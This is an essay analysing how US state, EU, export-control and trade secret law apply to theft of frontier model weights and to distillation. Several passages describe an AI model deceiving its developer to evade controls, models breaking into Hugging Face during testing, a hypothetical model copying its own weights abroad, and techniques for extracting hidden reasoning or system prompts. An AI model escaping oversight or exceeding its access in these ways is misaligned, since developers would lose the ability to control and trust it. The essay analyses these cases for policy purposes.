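Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies Larch's weights in early March 2027, and the developer finds out on 10 March. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt. The California and Illinois laws do not require the developer to report the theft to either state or to warn other developers, which the same service may well be attacking. If the developer has signed the European Code and sells access to Larch in Europe, it must tell the AI Office by 15 March, because the Code gives signatories five days to report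 a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the exfiltration of weights.

It is less clear whether a developer that has not signed must report a theft. Article 55 requires it to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act defines these by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer could argue that a theft with no visible effects has not yet caused any of these harms.

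In June, a criminal group uses a copy of Larch to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer may now have to report the theft in California and Illinois. In Illinois, it has 72 hours from when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that such an incident occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery but requires a faster report if death or injury is imminent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). But the developer would first need to learn that the attackers used Larch and that their copy was the stolen one. A hospital investigating a break-in is unlikely to find that out, so the developer might never report the theft.

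The developer's financial loss would not make the theft reportable either. The laws also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion in property damage, but only if a frontier model has helped someone create a weapon of mass destruction, committed certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The Illinois bill counts intangible property. When people steal the weights, the model has done none of these things. A fall in the developer's share price does not count as property damage, as a California State Assembly analysis notes.

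A developer may have to report a model that tries to copy its own weights to an outside server, even if nobody gets hurt. Under both laws, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that hid its activity while copying its weights could meet that test. The test requires deception by the model, so it would not cover a spy who copied the same files.

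The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face shows how hard this category may be to apply. The law covers only deception aimed at the developer, and it excludes evaluations designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would escape, so the exclusion may not apply. The published account also leaves unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI or just used an opening that nobody had noticed.

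The Illinois bill prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knew its weights had been stolen but announced that they were secure could face a penalty. Other rules may require a developer to disclose a theft, for instance if the company is publicly traded and the loss matters to investors.

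The public might not learn of a theft even if the developer reports it. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, though officials can pass them to the federal government. The state will publish annual anonymised summaries from 2029. Secrecy may encourage developers to report more candidly, but other developers could wait a long time for a warning about an attack that might also work on them.

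Smaller frontier developers have even less reason to report. The Illinois bill requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty section applies only to large ones. A company with $200 million in revenue and a very capable model would break the law by failing to report an incident, but would apparently face no fine under that section.

A developer may eventually be able to meet the Illinois requirements by following federal ones. The bill lets state officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires equivalent incident reporting and audits. The White House Accord is unlikely to qualify, because its published deadlines cover an auditor but no reporting duty.

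So far only California's Attorney General and the European Commission have had the power to impose penalties under these laws. The Commission has had it for four months. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale in Europe before August 2025 into compliance.

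## Copying a model through its answers

A rival can get much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks one model (the "teacher") many questions and trains another (the "student") on the answers. The developer can choose questions that target a particular skill, such as coding. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, describes four ways to use the teacher. The teacher can write practice problems with solutions, spell out its reasoning for the student to imitate, remove errors from training data, or grade the student's attempts at hard problems.

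The student has different weights from the teacher and often a different architecture. It learns only what the answers reveal, so its developer still needs a decent model to start from, plus chips and engineers. The teacher's safeguards may not carry over. Distillation is also an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI has sold customers tools for doing the same.

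### The accusations

OpenAI began complaining privately about DeepSeek soon after the Chinese company released its R1 model in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. In a memo quoted by The News, OpenAI described accounts linked to DeepSeek employees that used third-party services to hide where their requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

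Anthropic published figures later that month. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

- MiniMax had over 13 million, aimed at coding and the use of software tools.
- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, aimed at coding, data analysis, computer use and vision.
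- DeepSeek had over 150,000, aimed at reasoning, grading answers and finding politically safe replies to sensitive questions.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic said it traced the campaigns through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't check the underlying logs.

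OpenAI made a more specific accusation in September 2026. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that 4,000 users had sent 16,000 similar prompts on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of suspicious users reached 15,000 before OpenAI stopped them on 28 July. The users wanted the model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI sends to customers' software only in encrypted form. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence for that claim.

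In a memorandum on 23 April, the White House science office accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. It promised to share information with developers and explore ways to punish those responsible. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, eSecurity Planet reported.

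### How much the copying helped

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later. It also counts gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use. These errors don't disprove the main accusation, which two developers support with their own records, but they are a reason to be careful with the rest of the list.

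CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic detected contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It concludes that, even divided among the three companies, this is orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used for one stage of R1's training. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges. If those exchanges were of average length, its share would be roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than that one stage used. CNAS's comparison is much stronger for MiniMax. DeepSeek's total could be higher than this, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected and DeepSeek may have taken more from other developers.

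Nobody has measured how much the Chinese models gained from distillation. CNAS explains that a proper experiment would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones on practical coding tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because their developers distilled coding skills, or equally because they chose to spend their own limited computing power on coding.

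Better evidence comes from what happened when distillation got harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Z.AI had missed the planned release of its next flagship model, partly because of stronger defences against distillation. The claim comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI still released a smaller model that month. I think distillation has probably saved these companies a good deal of time and money, but the public evidence doesn't show that they depend on it.

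### Is an answer a trade secret?

A single answer is almost certainly not a trade secret. The developer gives it to a customer who has no duty to keep it confidential, and OpenAI and Anthropic have generally let customers own the answers they receive. A developer suing over distillation would have to argue that someone can take a trade secret by collecting many answers that are not secret individually.

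An American appeals court accepted an argument like this in Compulife v. Newman. Compulife had a valuable database of life insurance prices. Anyone could get a free quote from its website. The defendants hired a hacker whose software requested every possible quote for two postal areas, more than 43 million. The trial judge thought this was lawful because each quote was public. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit told him to reconsider. It held that the defendants might have taken a protected part of the database by collecting it piece by piece, and that using a bot to collect more than any human could might count as improper means. The court compared this to the aerial photographs of DuPont's unfinished plant. Compulife then won its trade secret claim, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld that result in August 2024.

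Distillers also use software to collect huge numbers of answers, so Compulife helps developers show improper means. It helps less with identifying the secret, because the 43 million quotes in that case were a copy of part of Compulife's database, while 16 million answers from Claude are not a copy of any part of its weights. The developer could claim the model's "capabilities" as the secret, but courts have rejected both vaguer and narrower claims for failing to identify what the defendant took. Courts in California, where most frontier developers are based, also don't have to follow the Eleventh Circuit.

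Hidden reasoning is a much better candidate for trade secret protection. OpenAI withholds it from customers, encrypts it and can point to the exact text that somebody extracted. It is also valuable to rivals. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and security tasks. Students that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. If a rival used the July method to extract the hidden reasoning of a developer's model, the developer would have a reasonable case that it had lost a trade secret. The rival would answer that it had only asked the model questions, and that the law allows reverse engineering.

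OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical could have tested that answer. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its competitor in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025. It accused Pathway of using a doctor's credentials to open an account and then tricking the system into revealing its hidden instructions, known as a system prompt. Pathway allegedly wanted the instructions rather than training data, so this wasn't distillation, but the case raised the same question of whether getting a secret by querying a model can count as stealing it. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on that question.

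Using false credentials to get access may matter more legally than querying the model. The DTSA lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, and Anthropic says the distillers used fraudulent accounts to get around its ban on Chinese customers. A defendant that openly bought access under its own name would have a much stronger argument that it was reverse engineering.

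### What terms of service can add

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. A customer who does so breaches the contract but doesn't necessarily misappropriate a trade secret. The DTSA counts breach of "a duty to maintain secrecy" as improper means, and a promise not to build a competing model is not a promise to keep something secret. In Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel (2012), a federal court in California dismissed a trade secret claim against a company that had reverse engineered a program in breach of its licence. The court held that the breach alone did not make the reverse engineering improper.

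European law gives contracts more weight. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows people to study and test a product they lawfully possess, provided they have no valid duty to limit what they learn from it. But it also allows them to study a product available to the public, and a defendant could argue that this includes a chatbot anyone can sign up for.

A contract claim has its own problems. The developer would have to show who was behind the accounts and what the copying cost it, then collect from a company in Beijing or Shanghai. In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), a California judge held that federal copyright law prevented X from using its terms of service to stop others from copying public posts that X didn't own. A distiller might make a similar argument about answers that belong to the customer. Terms of service still give a developer a clear reason to close accounts and some evidence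 that it tried to protect its model's hidden reasoning. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have sued any of the Chinese companies it accused.

### What was exported?

No weight file left the United States in any of these campaigns. The only possible export is the text of the answers, unless the government revives its disputed theory that using a model is an export. Distillers mostly want ordinary coding and reasoning, not instructions for making controlled items.

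Z.AI is a special case because it is on the Entity List. If Claude's answers counted as technology, sending them to Z.AI without a licence would have been illegal. As the sender, Anthropic could then face civil penalties, even if it didn't know who was asking. BIS would more likely pursue Z.AI and its resellers for causing the transfer by deception, but the risk of penalties gives a developer little reason to want its answers treated as exports. If the answers are only a service, the Entity List does not clearly forbid supplying them, since it restricts goods, software and technology.

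Controls on chips do more because a company needs chips to train a student model, though distillation may let it use fewer. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power.

### Security at the front door

A developer could protect its weights at SL5 and still have much of the model's ability copied through the answers it sells. At about four bytes per token, the paid answers in Lambert's estimate come to between 0.6 and 1.6 terabytes of text. The upper figure is almost as much data as a two-terabyte weight file.

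Some security frameworks include this threat. RAND's 2024 report lists distillation as an attack method, though most of the protections in its five security levels are for the weight files. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry for extracting a model through its interface, and so does a list of common risks from OWASP, a software security group. Developers are not legally required to follow any of these frameworks. The California and Illinois laws mention only the security of unreleased weights. The European duty of adequate cybersecurity might cover distillation, but the controls in the Code of Practice focus on weights.

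Developers have built defences against distillation because it loses them customers. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect suspicious patterns and has tightened its identity checks. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract reasoning. OpenAI closes thousands of accounts in a typical week, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the tests covered only known ways of extracting reasoning, and a distiller can still train on the final answers.

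These defences have drawbacks for honest customers. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see the model's reasoning, because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. The three security agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. A developer that suspected the wrong customer would be selling that customer bad answers without saying so.

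Copying is also harder to detect when customers reach a model through a cloud company. When customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud, their requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share them with the model's developer. CNAS notes that a distiller can therefore spread its questions over several providers so that none of them sees the whole campaign.

### Theft or ordinary learning?

Supporters of a separate prohibition argue that distillation takes the benefit of expensive research without paying for it. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, thinks Chinese companies can stay six to twelve months behind the United States for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. Google, which counted more than 100,000 requests in one campaign, calls distillation intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone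 their AI models*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents it as a safety problem too, since a student model can learn dangerous skills without the teacher model's safeguards.

On the other side, people have always learned from competitors' products, and companies that trained their models on other people's books and articles, often without permission, are in an awkward position to complain. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that American developers face several lawsuits over this practice. A broad ban on distillation could also hurt researchers. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used distillation to build its open Olmo 3 model. The Center for Data Innovation supports strong rules against industrial-scale extraction but urges policymakers to be cautious.

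A similar dispute arose in the United States over boat hulls. Florida banned people from using a finished hull as a mould for copies, because copiers avoided the designer's costs. In Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft (1989), the Supreme Court struck down the ban because federal patent law leaves unpatented products on public sale free to copy. Congress later gave hull designs their own limited protection. It could do the same for models, but it would have to decide how long the protection lasts and what people may still copy.

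I find the case for banning deception much stronger than the case for banning distillation. Fraudulent accounts and tricks that expose hidden reasoning are wrong regardless of what the distiller does with the answers. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as systematic "unauthorized" use of a model's outputs to improve another model. If Congress copied that definition, each developer could decide through its terms of service which competitors were breaking the law.

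The main bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the Commerce Department identify foreign companies that distil American models, and the resellers that help them. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April, but *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for its passage in mid-November. The bill does not make distillation trade secret theft, and no court has decided whether it is. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) recommends an amendment that would treat the listed companies as having taken part in such theft, so that the government could sanction them under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act.

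Another proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from legitimate sharing. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China also recommended penalizing "illicit extraction".

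The government already has the power to punish some of these companies but has been reluctant to use it. In *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, Stan (2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. China has since threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Zhou reported that, by mid-October, the government had not put any company on the list for distillation.

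## Where the regimes conflict and where none applies

Most of the rules do not apply to distillation because no file is transferred. They also do not apply in some cases where the weights do leave the developer's servers. In other cases, a developer that follows one set of rules creates problems for itself under another.

### Hiring a foreign researcher

Suppose a developer wants to hire a Chinese-born researcher for a job that needs direct access to the weight files. This is common. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 came from abroad or had studied there.

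Her immigration status matters more than her birthplace. If she is a permanent resident (green card holder), showing her the weights is not a deemed export, even if they are on the control list. *Title 8 § 1324b* of the U.S. Code (2020) also bars employers from rejecting or dismissing citizens, refugees, people with asylum or most permanent residents because of their citizenship status. It stops protecting permanent residents who don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The EAR take part of their definition of a foreign person from this section, so everyone it protects from citizenship discrimination can see controlled technology without an export licence.

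Employers still misapply export controls when hiring. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns that the export rules contain no hiring requirements, so a company can't use them to justify hiring only citizens. General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the department found that it had required permanent residents to produce foreign passports as part of its export checks.

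The pressure to hire only citizens grew in October 2026, when the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI had no indication that he took model weights, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) reported in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that he had a green card. The deemed export rule would therefore have let him see anything an American colleague could.

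Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes a report that two prominent technology executives responded to the arrest by urging the industry to focus on hiring US citizens. A developer that adopted this as a hiring rule would probably break § 1324b. The section lets an employer prefer a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen, but otherwise allows citizenship discrimination mainly when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The government could create such a requirement, and Just Security cites a report that officials considered barring AI companies' foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

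If the researcher has only a work visa, § 1324b does not bar the developer from rejecting her over her citizenship, though an older civil rights law, 42 U.S.C. § 1981, might. She is also a foreign person under the EAR. Frontier weights are probably not on the control list as of December 2026, so she usually needs no licence to work with them. Another letter like the one Anthropic received in June could impose a licence requirement immediately. The developer would then have to apply for an individual licence for her and deny her access to the weights while it waited.

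The developer may not exclude her for being Chinese by birth, whatever her status. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids larger employers to discriminate by national origin in hiring or job assignments. It exempts jobs under a government security programme, but no such programme appears to cover private companies' weights.

Security standards call for vetting, which a developer can do without sorting people by birthplace. Just Security recommends reviewing travel, foreign contacts and finances, with closer review for people who have more access. Most staff would need only a check of their status and of government lists, while the few who could move raw weights would be vetted much more closely. A developer that applies the same checks to Americans has a good answer to a discrimination claim, although researchers with family in China will still have more to explain than those whose family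 is in the United States.

California law creates another obstacle. An employer that buys an investigative report on a candidate must tell her what the investigation covers and let her request a copy of the report. A witness from the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company would not want to show the result to a possible spy. A presidential memorandum from June offers AI companies federal help with vetting, and the government could keep the sensitive findings to itself. Developers are also building their own counterintelligence teams. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had hired 33 counterintelligence staff so far that year, up from 14 in 2025.

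### Letting an outside evaluator in

Outside evaluators test whether a model is dangerous, and some tests need more access than a customer gets. An evaluator might retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or record the values it computes internally as it runs. Sending the evaluator a copy of the weights would make this easy, but it would also give thieves another copy to try to steal.

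Trade secret law permits such sharing if the evaluator agrees to keep the weights confidential. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) also makes outside testing easier. Giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it under the bill, so the developer need not publish a transparency report first. A large developer must describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the bill does not specify how much access they should get.

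Export controls cause more problems for testing a model than for handling its weights. Biological and hacking evaluations are designed to elicit answers that might be controlled technology, and anyone running the tests will see those answers. Just Security warns that the separate American rules on military technology include a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. A developer may therefore have to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related evaluations, even if they could lawfully use the model for other work.

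Bringing the evaluator to the weights is safer than sending the weights to the evaluator. This works well for ordinary questions but less well for studying a model's internal calculations, because they produce so much data. Suppose a model has 100 layers (stages of calculation), each of which passes on 10,000 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, a full record is two megabytes per token. If the secure network lets out only 100 kilobits per second, sending out the record of one 1,000-token answer would take about 44 hours. The evaluator would have to analyse it inside the secure network and take out only the results.

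A confidentiality agreement can also stop an evaluator from telling the public that a developer protects its weights poorly. Federal law lets the evaluator report a suspected violation of law to officials in confidence, but weak protection of weights often violates no law. Kilic argues that companies increasingly cite trade secrets to refuse access and disclosure, and calls for public interest exceptions. An exception would put little secrecy at risk if it let approved evaluators work on the developer's premises, but would be much harder to defend if it let them take copies away.

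### What a public framework can leave out

California requires large developers to publish their security practices but lets them redact whatever is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full text for five years.

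A description of security measures may not be a trade secret. In NRA Group v. Durenleau, the court held that passwords didn't qualify because they had no value apart from the information they protected, and a defendant could say the same about security measures. The developer might answer that its security design took years of research and would save a competitor money. But it has little need to win that argument, because cybersecurity is a separate ground for redaction.

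The requirement that redactions be necessary could still limit what developers hide. A thief would benefit from knowing which monitoring software the developer uses or which employees hold the encryption keys, but would probably gain little from reading that the defences are meant to stop criminal syndicates. A reasonable reading of the law would therefore require the developer to publish its security goal but let it hide the details. However, no public dispute over a redaction appears to have reached a court.

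The unredacted text may be more useful than the published one. After a theft, the Attorney General could compare it with what the developer did. A defendant in a trade secret case could do the same if the judge ordered the developer to disclose it in confidence.

### A theft that comes to light late or never

If a foreign intelligence service copied Larch in March 2027 and the developer found out in March 2029, the developer would normally have until March 2032 to sue. The DTSA gives an owner three years from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. If the defendant could show that the developer had ignored obvious warnings in March 2027, the deadline would be March 2030. Prosecutors generally have five years from the crime itself, although someone who later sends or possesses the files may commit a new offence.

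These deadlines are long compared with the useful life of a model. By 2029 Larch might be worse than a free model, so an order to stop using Larch would be worth little. The developer could still claim damages for the earlier years, but it would need evidence. If it deletes its access logs after 12 months, it will have no logs from the month of the theft.

A two-year delay is realistic, since Google took more than 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. OpenAI's staff found the recorder in the conference room about two days after it was allegedly installed, but a recorder is a visible object. OpenAI reported no indication that the engineer had taken weights, but the reliability of that report depends on how well its systems would have recorded such a theft.

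Reporting duties don't help much here because they begin only when a developer discovers an incident. The California and Illinois laws do not expressly require developers to search for intruders, so a developer that searches less carefully will have less to report.

If nobody discovers a theft, nobody can sue, prosecute or impose sanctions over it. Only measures that work even when an attack goes unnoticed can help, such as encryption and limits on how fast data can leave the building.

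### Weights the developer gives away

A developer that publishes its weights gives up their secrecy, usually takes them outside the EAR, and no longer needs to guard them from theft. California still requires a transparency report, because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for copying. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

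Whether taking model weights violates trade secret law can depend on whether they have already been published. If an employee takes the weights to a rival a month before their planned publication, they are still secret and the rival may owe damages, though perhaps only for its month's head start. A hacker who breaks in and copies the same files a day after publication still commits a crime by breaking in, but has not stolen a trade secret.

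Lawmakers left this gap for openly released weights partly on purpose. Researchers and small companies benefit from open models, and a government cannot sensibly treat weights as stolen when their developer chose to release them. What people do with the weights after release, including removing the model's safeguards, is a harder problem, and none of the three regimes deals with it well.

They also do little about foreign weights that Americans download. The House Homeland Security Committee found in November 2026 that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It also found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative, and its first group of recommendations is about building one. A government that followed this advice would have good reason not to require licences for publishing American weights.

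### A model that copies itself out

Suppose that Larch, while working as an agent on its developer's network, copies its own weights to a rented server abroad without any instruction from an employee or help from an outsider. No court appears to have decided a case like this, so lawyers would have to argue by analogy to earlier cases.

If a model copied its own weights to a rented server, there would be no human taker under trade secret law, although the company renting out the server might become liable if it knowingly used the files. If the files spread publicly before anyone noticed, the developer could lose its trade secret and have nobody to sue. A later defendant might argue that the developer had failed to take reasonable measures against its own software. The European Code of Practice now includes measures against self-exfiltration, so the developer could hardly call the risk unforeseeable.

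Export controls could make the developer responsible. The EAR define an export as an actual transmission out of the United States, whether or not anyone intended it. In an ordinary theft, the thief is the exporter. Here the developer owns the model and the network, and no person chose to send the files. BIS could compare Larch to a badly configured backup program. If such a program copied controlled files to a server in Iran, the company that ran it would probably have exported them and could owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know about the transfer.

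The developer would answer that the EAR define an exporter as the person with authority to determine and control the sending of an item, and that it never authorised this transfer and tried to prevent it. This argument is reasonable, but weaker than the one a victim of human theft could make, because the developer chose to run Larch and gave it network access.

Under today's rules the argument would often be unnecessary. Unlisted weights can usually go to a server in Germany without a licence, so BIS would have a case mainly if the server was in an embargoed country or belonged to a company on the Entity List. Under 4E091, which required a licence worldwide, the developer could have faced a penalty almost wherever Larch had gone. BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty, so a developer in doubt would have some incentive to report the escape.

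Safety laws deal with this danger more directly. California requires large developers to say how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But if a model escapes, the developer's duty to report it depends mainly on whether the model hurt someone or deceived the developer.

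### Security levels as evidence in court

RAND wrote its security levels as recommendations, but a developer suing over stolen weights could still call an expert to testify that its defences met SL3. That would be strong evidence of reasonable measures, because owners have kept their trade secrets with much weaker protections. It would not be conclusive, because the developer would have to prove what protections it had in place, and a poorly guarded backup could ruin its case. If SL4 protections became much cheaper, SL3 might also no longer count as reasonable for a model worth billions.

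A developer that fell short of SL3 would not automatically lose trade secret protection either, because the DTSA requires reasonable measures rather than a particular security level. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a developer at SL2, the developer could point out that RAND doesn't expect even SL3 to stop such an attacker.

A published promise makes the developer's position harder to defend. If it had promised SL3 and reached only SL2, the defendant would argue that the developer itself considered SL3 reasonable. The developer could reply that it had aimed higher than the law requires. A judge might accept that, but a jury could easily conclude that the company knew what it should do and didn't do it.

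A developer might also argue that its competitors' security was no better, but a court could still hold it liable. In The T.J. Hooper, the leading American case on industry custom, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither had a working radio receiver, which would have let its captain hear the weather warnings. Receivers were cheap, but most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable in 1932, writing that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

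If a criminal group used a stolen model to attack a hospital and an injured patient sued the developer for negligence, then under Hand's ruling the developer could not defend itself solely by showing that it had followed common practice. Common practice would still be evidence of what is reasonable. The comparison is limited because SL5 is expensive and complex, unlike a radio receiver.

Hand later put his approach to negligence into a formula, in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

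B < P × L

A security control can be optional under trade secret law but necessary under this negligence formula. Suppose a control costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion theft by one percentage point. It saves the developer $10 million on average, so leaving it out looks reasonable for trade secret purposes. If the theft would also cost other people $4 billion, the control's average total savings rise to $50 million, and leaving it out looks negligent. A developer could therefore keep its trade secret and still owe money to the people harmed by the theft.

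The patient would also have to prove that the attackers used the stolen copy, and courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a criminal's attack on strangers. A broken security promise might help her. California's Evidence Code presumes negligence when someone violates a statute and injures a person the statute aims to protect, in a way it aims to prevent. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework, so breaking a promise in the framework also violates the statute. The developer would reply that only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

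Export compliance can also serve as evidence that a developer took reasonable measures to protect its trade secrets. Companies that handle controlled technology often write a technology control plan, which sets out who may access which information. According to Just Security, BIS looks for physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks. A developer that wrote and followed such a plan could show it to a jury, even if it had never needed an export licence.

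| Case | Trade secret law | Export controls | Security standards and safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign researcher | Permits access under a duty of confidence | Usually permit access today; green-card holders need no licence | Higher levels require vetting, but discrimination law limits how |
| Outside evaluator | Permits access under a duty of confidence | Usually permit access, but some test answers may need a licence | Favour testing on the developer's premises; state laws set no depth of access |
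| Public security framework | Gives the developer one ground for redaction | Ignore it | State laws require publication but allow redactions |
| Theft found late or never | Allows a lawsuit within three years of discovery; no remedy if nobody finds out | Rarely penalise the victim; may penalise a thief whom officials identify | Encryption and data limits still work; reporting starts with discovery |
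| Weights published by choice | Protection of the files ends | Usually do not apply | Duties to secure the weights mostly end; California requires a transparency report |
| Model that copies itself out | No human taker, though a later user may be liable | The developer may be the exporter if the transfer needed a licence | California requires risk summaries; reporting depends mainly on injury or deception |

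## Which regime gives a developer reason to prevent theft

Much of the law on weight theft applies only after the theft or lets the developer choose its own level of protection. How much a developer spends on protection therefore depends mainly on what it expects to lose from a theft. A rule helps prevent theft only if it changes the developer's decision about how much to spend.

### What a developer will pay for

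Suppose a developer spends x dollars a year on security. The yearly chance of a theft is then p(x), which falls as x rises, and a theft would cost the developer L. Its expected yearly cost is:

x + p(x) × L

The developer minimizes this total by spending on security until the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar of expected loss. The first few million might buy access logs and login checks that stop most amateurs, but each further million usually buys less protection. The total excludes losses to other people, which Learned Hand's negligence formula includes.

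An invented example shows how much this matters. A developer could move up one security level for an extra $300 million a year, which would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and cost other people $20 billion, mostly through cyberattacks that use the stolen model. The higher level would save:

- for the developer, 6% × $2 billion = $120 million a year
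- for everyone together, 6% × $22 billion = $1.32 billion a year

The developer declines the higher level of security because it would spend $300 million to save $120 million. Society would have gained $1.02 billion after the cost of the security. The developer would buy the higher level only if a theft cost it at least $5 billion.

A 2002 result in security economics by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb supports this conclusion. They showed that, under two common assumptions about how spending reduces risk, a company should never spend more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss on security. The developer expects to lose $200 million a year at the lower level, so it should spend at most about $74 million more.

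The gain to society may be smaller than $1.32 billion. Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991), in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, point out that an owner's loss is not necessarily a loss to society, because competitors and their customers can benefit from the secret's use. A thief who fails to steal from one developer may also turn to a rival with an equally good model. If two-thirds of the prevented thefts moved to a rival, the higher level would save society $440 million a year, which is still more than it costs.

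Nobody knows the real probabilities, and developers may be badly placed to estimate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. A company that has never detected a state attack could easily underestimate the chance of one.

### Putting the rules into the sum

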